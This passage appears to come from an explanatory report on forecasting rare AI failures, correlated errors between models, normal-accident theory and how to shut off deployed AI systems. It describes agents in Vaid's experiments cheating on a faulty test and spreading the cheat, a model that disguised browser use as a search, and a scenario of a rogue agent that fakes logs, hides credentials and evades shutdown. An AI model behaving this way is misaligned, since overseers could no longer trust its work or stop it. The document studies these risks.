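Butler and Finelli also considered a shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. On a straight line through the logarithms of these figures, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each successive bug appears less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

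Part of this argument doesn't apply to language models. Flight-control software has to run in real time, and Butler and Finelli thought few projects could afford more than ten test systems. They accepted that testing could work for a slow system that testers can run much faster than it runs in service. A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, and so can run a million test tasks. But customers can run thousands of copies too, so the number of tasks in deployment can grow as easily as the number in testing. Someone also has to check whether each output is right, which is much harder for a hospital's discharge letter than for a sum.

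### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

Testers can learn more by also estimating how likely each request is to produce a dangerous answer than by only counting failures. A harmless answer to a dangerous request counts as a pass, but the same request might produce a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

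The researchers first choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and estimate its elicitation probability for each of several hundred requests. They then use the ten riskiest requests to work out how quickly the highest probability rises as the sample grows. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that if the highest probability is written as 10^(−k), k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

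For example, suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 100,000 has a probability of about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%. A developer who has tested only a thousand requests and seen no dangerous answer still has reason to expect one.

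Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since a developer who expects ten failures a day might get one or a hundred.

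The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it. Each forecast is based on ten requests, so it also depends on which requests were sampled. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations up to a factor of about a thousand, while popular models receive billions of requests. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because estimating the chance of every dangerous wording took too much computation.

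Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate that chance with fewer answers. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely to give some answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. This gave usable estimates of one-in-10,000 risks from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another sampling method for single rare events and presents it as a complement to Jones and colleagues' forecasts of how risk grows with use.

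The estimates that need less compute also showed how much wording matters. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One ordinary rewording, with no trick in it, raised the chance to 19%. Testing a single phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to another. Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst case in a large set of reworded requests from a random 30% of them, but their method requires access to the model's parameters, which customers and regulators rarely have.

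A third approach replays real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the old model's last reply from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements and compared the results with what happened after release. Among kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency rose or fell 84% of the time. For kinds involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test prompts.

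Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the largest errors to imperfect imitation of the live service, including its tools, and fewer to changes in what users asked. Better engineering might remove many of these errors.

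According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation cannot measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would occur about 500 times daily. OpenAI acknowledges that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, which is consistent with the 10% chance of seeing one calculated above.

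### Where the formulas break

The exposure formula and the rule of three both require the failure rate to be the same in testing and in use. Suppose the insurer's model garbles half of all claims written in two languages, but the developer tests it on a million claims that each use only one. The test finds no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million. If one real claim in a thousand is bilingual, the true rate in use is 500 per million. The upper bound is correct only for claims like those in the test.

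A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.2 classified almost all the traditional test material as a test, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of replayed ones. Replaying real conversations may reduce both this problem and the mismatch between test claims and real ones.

The formulas also require failures to be independent, but a thousand copies of one model have the same blind spots, unlike a thousand clerks. The average number of failures is still Np, but they come in bursts. There can be none for a long time, until one day a new type of form reaches every office and every copy mishandles it. A test with no failures is also less reassuring, because a million similar tasks may be equivalent to only a few thousand independent trials. Limiting the damage may also require stopping every copy at once.

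A small experiment in medical education illustrates how uneven failures can be. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had 12 models extract information about 60 exam questions and ran the task three times. GLM-5.1 got every question right in two runs and refused to read the file in the third. Its average failure rate was one third, although each run either succeeded or failed completely.

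### Errors that different models share

An obvious remedy is to use several different models, or to have one model check another. Software engineers tried the equivalent with ordinary programs by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority output. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But testers cannot confirm that the versions are independent, because even if joint failures were a thousand times as common as independence implies, a century of testing could easily pass without one. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict.

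Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a larger fraction of those mistakes will be shared.

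Some of this agreement arises because well-written exam questions include a tempting wrong answer, which people choose too. The agreement still limits how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of Colombian legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of them.

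Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine models with an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such question. The questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics, where answers are clearer. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems,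 the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that checking models two at a time underestimates how often they all fail together.

Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both would accept 9.8%, and with 0.26, 8.2%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from about 0.36 to 0.26. They judged truth from the models' internal states, and shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims.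 With another way of reading those states, shared mistakes rose slightly. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different family.

All of these measurements concern fairly common errors. Nobody can infer from them how often two models share a one-in-ten-million failure, and measuring that directly would run into the problem Butler and Finelli described.

### Known rates and unknown kinds

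Jones and colleagues have to specify a behaviour before they can estimate its probability, so their method can forecast how often a known kind of failure will occur but can't discover new kinds. The insurer could have used it to anticipate garbled bilingual claims only if someone had already thought to look for them.

A model may also have many rare failure modes. Suppose it has a thousand, each occurring once in ten million tasks. A test of a million tasks would produce about a hundred failures, belonging to about 95 different modes. Even if the developer fixed all 95, about 905 would remain. At 100 million tasks a day, the model would still fail about 9,000 times a day in ways the test had missed. The real number and frequency of such modes are unknown, but the example shows why fixing every failure found in testing may remove only a small part of the total. Releasing a model in stages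 can expose more of these modes if people notice and report the failures.

Open-ended searches can find some new kinds of failure before release. Williams and colleagues used an automatic auditor to search their simulated conversations for misbehaviour that was not on their list. In a retrospective test, it found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers identified in the real conversations they studied, but it was also the most frequent kind they measured. We can therefore infer little from this test about whether the auditor would find a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

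## Failures that arise between connected parts

A failure rate measures how often one model fails at one task, but most deployed models are connected to databases, other models, programs that act on their output, and staff who check some of it. Two faults that are harmless on their own can do serious damage together, and someone who tests each part separately will miss this.

Suppose the insurer's model drops a line from every bilingual claim. A second program compares each claim's total with the sum of its lines and flags any mismatch as possible fraud. A third program runs overnight and suspends any policy with three flags. A family that files three bilingual claims after a car crash could lose its cover by morning. The second and third programs worked as their designers intended, but without them the dropped line would have been a minor error that a clerk could correct.

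### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents that arise between connected parts in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the fact that any part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators. Designers therefore add alarms and backups. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, defeat the safeguards and mystify the operators. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents can be very rare.

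Two properties make a system prone to failures between connected parts. One is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect each other in unfamiliar and unplanned ways. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage has this property. An assembly line doesn't, because a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow calls systems like the assembly line linear.

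The other property is tight coupling, a connection between parts so direct and fast that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, operators can't delay a step, change the order of steps or easily find a substitute for something that is missing. Perrow placed systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
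| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

When part of a dam fails, engineers understand what is happening but can't isolate the damage. The parts of a university often interact in unexpected ways, but staff can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, operators may neither understand the problem nor have time to work it out.

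Perrow argued that such a plant also needs two incompatible kinds of management. Its tight coupling requires central control, because the response must be immediate and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But its complexity requires local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow saw no clear solution except a massive and inefficient redesign.

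Checking parts one at a time does not solve the problem, because some failures come from combinations of faulty parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and about 3.9 million possible groups of four. Suppose each part is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that four particular parts are all faulty at a given moment is one in 100 million, so an engineer could reasonably ignore that combination. The chance that at least four of the 100 parts are faulty, however, is about 1.8%. Most of these combinations do no harm, but nobody can check all 3.9 million to find the ones that do.

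### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US nuclear regulator, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically.
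2. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, although instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed.
3. Cooling water escaped through the valve. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high.
4. The operators turned off the coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate, and cut back the emergency water to keep the tank from filling up. The water around the core fell and the core overheated.

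Over half of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, although the regulator reports no detectable effects on anyone's health. Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any of the four on its own. They followed their training, and doing so made the accident worse.

Some engineers may have foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes an incident in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck and operators cut back the emergency water in the same way. That reactor was running at about 9% of capacity and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with this equipment. The memo circulated inside the company for about a year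 and a half, and the company sent the warning only after the accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also described much of the sequence in a report on a similar reactor.

These warnings mean that Three Mile Island doesn't count as an unforeseen failure. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Power companies were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. The control room operators also didn't know they were in the situation the memo described. An AI developer that gets thousands of user complaints a day could likewise miss the one that describes a coming accident, because it would look like the rest.

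### Organisations with few accidents

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed likely to have disasters but had avoided them. Karl Weick soon joined them. The first three organisations were the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*.

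Their findings suggest an answer to Perrow's dilemma about management. These organisations were hierarchical in routine work, but in an emergency decisions moved to whoever had the relevant expertise, regardless of rank. Staff trained continuously, and on the carriers a second crew member watched what the first one did. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan on the assumption behind this research, that a well-designed organisation can compensate for human weaknesses and act more rationally than any individual. The first recommendation it lists from Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe is to pay attention to weak signals of unexpected events. Someone at Babcock & Wilcox who had followed that advice might have taken the Davis-Besse memo more seriously.

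Nancy Leveson, the engineer who had shown with John Knight that separately written programs often fail together, thinks both sides misdescribe the systems they study. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Its good record therefore doesn't refute Perrow. The Berkeley group's organisations also had stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. Few organisations have that, and a company that replaces its AI model every few months certainly doesn't.

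Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part met its specification. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, sensors on the legs produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software followed its instructions to treat that signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

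On this view, safety depends on constraints, which are rules about what the whole system must never do. For example, the power to a machine must never be on while its access door is open. Designers identify the constraints, make sure that a person or device enforces each one, and check that whoever or whatever is in control has accurate information about what the system is doing. The lander's software had inaccurate information, since it registered a landing that had not happened. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backup parts often fail to help, because they do nothing about errors in the design. But designers can also remove hazards or separate parts from each other, which may make a system simpler.

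### Weighing the three accounts

Perrow's chart does not match accident records well. He rated commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues note that commercial aircraft have very few accidents and that no nuclear weapon had detonated accidentally in more than 60 years. Oil refineries and mines have been dangerous, although he rated their industries as less prone to system accidents. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Perrow, because he says that system accidents are rare and that most accidents in every industry come from the failure of a single component. In a fair test, engineers would rate designs for complexity and coupling without seeing their accident records, then compare systems with similar hazards. Perrow reports that a study of chemical plants measured both properties and supported the theory.

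To test the Berkeley group's account, researchers would have to choose organisations by their practices and only then look up their accidents. Roberts concedes that most of this research still starts with organisations that the researchers already consider reliable. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether organisations with more accidents trained just as hard.

Leveson's account is hard to refute, because after any accident an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented it. To test it, engineers would have to write down the constraints in advance and count the serious accidents that occur while all of them hold. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines against flooding, comes closest to such a test. According to Leveson and colleagues, it had gone 45 years without losing a submarine through a failure of the hull. But SUBSAFE deals with one well-understood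 hazard, and preventing flooding rarely conflicts with a submarine's other goals.

In *The limits of safety*, Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's by examining accidents and near-accidents involving US nuclear weapons. He concluded that the military's backup systems, strict discipline and long experience had not made the arsenal safe. According to a conference summary, *Limits of safety*, additional safety devices often created hidden ways for several things to fail at once, and the interests of particular groups got in the way of learning from near-accidents. Perrow took this to show that the Berkeley group was wrong. Leveson and colleagues answer that the same incidents could show either how lucky the military had been or how well its defences worked. Near-accidents can't show which is true, but they are good evidence that an organisation can have serious warnings and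 learn little from them.

### Complex or only opaque

Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that Perrow's theory applied to AI, and Federico Bianchi and colleagues made a similar case in 2023. Whether they are right depends on what makes a learned system complex. Perrow's idea of complexity concerns how failures in different parts of a system combine. This is different from the opacity of a large model, where nobody can fully trace how it produces an answer.

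A model without access to tools might answer questions for a clerk who checks every answer before using it. Even if no one understands how the model works, all its failures reach the clerk as wrong answers, which the clerk can discard. The model is one unreliable component of the office, and if the clerk misses an error and a customer loses money, that is an ordinary component failure.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* against treating a large model as a single part. Doing so only seems to reduce the number of interactions, because the model combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions. This is a good reason to expect difficulty in finding the cause of a wrong answer. An opaque model also brings indirect information and limited understanding, both of which Perrow lists as features of complex systems. But failures in different parts can interact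 to cause an accident only if those parts are connected, so integration matters more here than model scale. A small model connected to the fraud check and the suspension program can take part in a normal accident, while a huge one whose answers go only to the clerk probably can't.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) calls AI complex partly because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which it compares with water freezing. This is weak support because many of these jumps result from the choice of metric. The paper's argument about connections is stronger. A power cut can take down parts of the internet, which can cause further power cuts. Similarly, a minor defect in a model used by many products can affect all of them. Kolt and colleagues infer that AI systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks than systems connected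 to many others.

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the hazards behind the Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* disasters but failed to act for organisational, political and economic reasons. Perrow agrees that these three were avoidable. They disagree about Three Mile Island, which Kroll and colleagues put in the same group but Perrow considers unpreventable. If most disasters follow ignored warnings, better incentives to act on those warnings would prevent more disasters than better foresight would.

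In one of their cases, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An AI model that has performed well in one product may likewise be unsafe in another, because its safety depends on the system around it.

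### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how connections change the behaviour of AI agents. It covers 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Every agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway, for example by writing in the wrong answer for that input.

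Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of teammates' submitted code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record with their labels, and 34% of the agents who saw them cheated. One likely reason is that the record gave agents a working method as well as a sign of approval. A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat worked better, unless the check had already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the check had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if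 the cheat had no label.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

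A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have seen a 7% cheating rate and had no reason to expect 94% in a team. Some of the difference comes from a single sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence but no teammates' work to see, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, or 44%. A test of one agent would therefore have revealed much of the problem if it had used the team's instructions. The rest appeared only when agents could see each other's work. In an experiment that controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record, the cheating rate was 44% with none and 96% with one.

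Connections do not affect all models this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the headline percentages mostly reflect that model's behavior. Vaid also notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models.

The experiments provide little evidence about how often such failures cause accidents in use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and no one relied on the results. The experiments revealed an unexpected way for reward hacking to spread, but reward hacking itself was already well known. The agents worked in rounds, so a supervisor could have stopped the network between rounds. In Perrow's terms, the networks were loosely coupled, unlike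 a group of agents that act on each other's output within seconds.

### When stopping one part disturbs the others

Switching off one part of a connected system can change the conditions under which other parts work. At Three Mile Island, the automatic shutdown of the reactor worked, but radioactive material in the core kept producing heat and still needed cooling water. The core melted after the operators shut off the pumps and reduced the emergency water supply. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software turned off the engines while the craft still needed them.

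Whether stopping a system is dangerous depends on whether it has a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system and whatever relied on it do no serious harm. Leveson and colleagues compare landings on aircraft carriers and at busy airports. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor is allowed to abort a landing. The sailor doesn't need to know what else is happening, because there is usually little other traffic and the plane can fly on. At a busy airport, aborting a landing can remove one danger but create another, because pilots who did so have come too close to planes taking off on a crossing runway.

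The insurer could have this problem with its own programs. If it switches off the faulty model at midnight, the fraud check may receive claims with a total but no lines, and flag them all. The overnight program would then suspend policies much faster than before. Whoever stops the model has to know what each connected program does when its input disappears, or stop those programs first. Kolt and colleagues imagine a harder case in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres that AI runs on. Shutting down that AI could eventually overheat the computers needed to restart it.

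Such chains are not inevitable. Perrow writes that many computer systems failed because they could not handle the change to the year 2000, but that the failures stayed isolated instead of spreading as many people had feared, partly because people had spent years preparing. He concludes that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought. The theory best fits single, tightly coupled systems. If people can wait a day for a model's output or get it elsewhere, stopping the model is unlikely to cause anything worse than the loss of its work.

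Tight coupling also makes it hard to decide when to step in. Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early, even on limited information, because later action may no longer contain the damage, just as closing borders does little once an epidemic has spread. But the operators at Three Mile Island acted early on limited information and shut off the wrong thing.

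## What it takes to shut off a deployed system

Anyone who wants to stop a deployed AI system has several things they could shut off. A factory can have one switch that stops every machine, but Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at Berkeley, says an equivalent for AI is "more of an aspiration than a reality" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

Stoppability is how quickly and completely people can shut a system down once someone decides to, and how little loss the shutdown causes. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the shutdown was quick and complete, but it also cut off every American customer.

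### What there is to stop

In the case of the insurer's model, people could stop at least six different things:

| What stops | Who can stop it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One task, such as tonight's batch of claims | The insurer | Nothing |
| The insurer's account | The developer or the insurer | All the insurer's other work with the model |
| The model's service | The developer | The hospitals' letters and the software companies' code |
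| A data centre | The company that operates it | Every other program running in the building |
| A network path | Internet and network companies | Other traffic on the same path |
| A power supply | The electricity company | Everything on that supply without backup power |

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the places where a system can be stopped "intervention levels." Each level has one or more owners, who have technical control of the stop and can carry out an order to use it. The owner may not be the company that built the AI. For example, if a developer runs its model on rented machines, only the company renting them out can disconnect the building that houses them.

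At most levels, operators can make either a narrow stop or a broad one. A network company can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect a single chip or everything it houses. Broad stops disrupt more people. But a stop at a lower level isn't always broader, since disconnecting one chip affects far fewer customers than switching off a popular model.

Different incidents also need different stops. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can block that person's address or access. If an agent has left a closed test environment without its developer noticing, several organisations may have to coordinate broad stops. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials need to know before they give an order: where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop and how to reach them, and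 how to check that it worked.

With a narrow stop, the insurer can send bilingual claims to clerks and keep using the model for the rest, while the hospitals and software companies carry on as before. This works only if the fault is confined to bilingual claims. The clerk has seen one symptom of an unexpected failure, and the same fault might be dropping lines from bilingual discharge letters. Until engineers find the cause, a narrow stop may miss part of the problem, and a broad one may halt work that is fine. A firm that had foreseen the failure would have a better idea of which uses it affects, so unforeseen failures push people towards broader and more disruptive stops.

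Shutting off a system for only some users also requires a way to identify those users. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic could not cut off only foreign nationals in June because it could not verify its users' nationality at scale.

### Six rungs and how each can fail

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Their white paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, deals with loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system that acts on its own. The responses become less precise and more costly further along the ladder:

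1. The developer, or the company using the system, monitors it and notices the problem. This fails if the system conceals its activity or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and cancels its credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. This fails if the agent holds credentials that no human knows about.
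3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome this but would take time.
5. The authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility. They would have to reach many private firms, and a single missed connection would be a problem. The legal powers for this are unsuitable, untested or both.
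6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts off the electricity. This fails if backup power keeps the facility running or the agent can use computers outside US jurisdiction.

There is some evidence for the first two kinds of failure. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and note that agents have obtained and used credentials unknown to their operators. They base their case for the later failures more on who owns the equipment and what the law allows.

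They illustrate the ladder with an imaginary case. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a data centre. Under the licence, the developer has no control over the resulting agent, so it can't shut the agent down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of its access, and it sends the firm false logs. The first three rungs all fail, even though the model was never open to the public and the machines are in a known building.

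Five of the six rungs depend on detection, because nobody tries them unless somebody has detected a problem. If each rung failed one time in ten, the ladder would therefore fail at least one time in ten. Six backups that failed independently at that rate would all fail only one time in a million. The rungs' failures also aren't independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, break into the systems that would carry it out, and falsify the monitoring.

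Most failures will never reach that point. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from human misuse and ordinary malfunctions because, in the latter two cases, the authorities can order an owner to act. The insurer's dropped lines are an ordinary malfunction, which the insurer or the developer could stop at once. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. He thought local action could be enough for the incidents known by September 2026.

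### Why cutting the power may take too long

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* finds that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the obstacle is mainly legal. Grid rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial facility in this kind of emergency, and the people who wrote them didn't have in mind a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away without anyone's instruction. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

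Physical obstacles would remain even with better law. Officials would first have to find the right building. In two recent events, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power. So even an immediate, lawful order to the electricity company could leave the computers on until the backup power ran out or someone went in and turned it off.

The finding is fairly narrow, covering US law and the places where developers or their customers run models. Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines, with nobody able or willing to stop the software. They think people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. An agent that can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order would escape a power cut regardless of the law. The paper also doesn't cover controls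 built into the model or cooperation between countries.

The finding also concerns forcing a data centre operator to shut down. An operator that wants to turn off its own machines needs no court order. The paper gives good reason not to rely on cutting grid power as a last resort, but little reason to think that AI systems are hard to stop when their owners cooperate.

### Where the time goes

The delay between the start of a failure and a confirmed stop has four parts:

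time to stop = detection + decision + execution + verification

Suppose the insurer's model handles 40 bilingual claims a day, and an update causes it to start dropping lines. A clerk notices after 12 days. Managers take six hours to decide to send bilingual claims to staff instead. Changing the setting takes five minutes, and checking that none of these claims still reach the model takes two hours.

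| Part | Time | Share of the total | Claims arriving meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 days | 97.3% | 480 |
| Decision | 6 hours | 2.0% | 10 |
| Execution | 5 minutes | 0.03% | Fewer than 1 |
| Verification | 2 hours | 0.7% | 3 |

An instantaneous off switch would spare less than one claim from the fault. If the insurer compared a few claims with their originals every other day and found the fault after two days, it would spare 400. The factory owner in Norbert Wiener's bottle factory example had the same problem, because he learned too late that he should have stopped production.

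The time it takes to decide matters more when damage is fast and obvious. Suppose an agent starts deleting one file a second. An automatic monitor raises the alarm after 10 seconds, an engineer spends 20 minutes finding someone with the authority to stop the agent, and the stop takes 30 seconds. By then the agent has deleted 1,240 files, 1,200 of them during the engineer's search. The firm could save most of those files by deciding in advance who may stop the agent and on what evidence. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

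Execution takes longest when the people who control the machines won't or can't act. The authorities then need a court order or the cooperation of many companies, which could take days or weeks. Nitzberg suggests building a keep-alive signal into data-centre chips, so that each chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. This could cut execution time to about a minute, even if nobody knew which chips were running the agent. The signal wouldn't help anyone notice the problem or agree that it was serious, and an accidental break in it would stop machines that were working properly.

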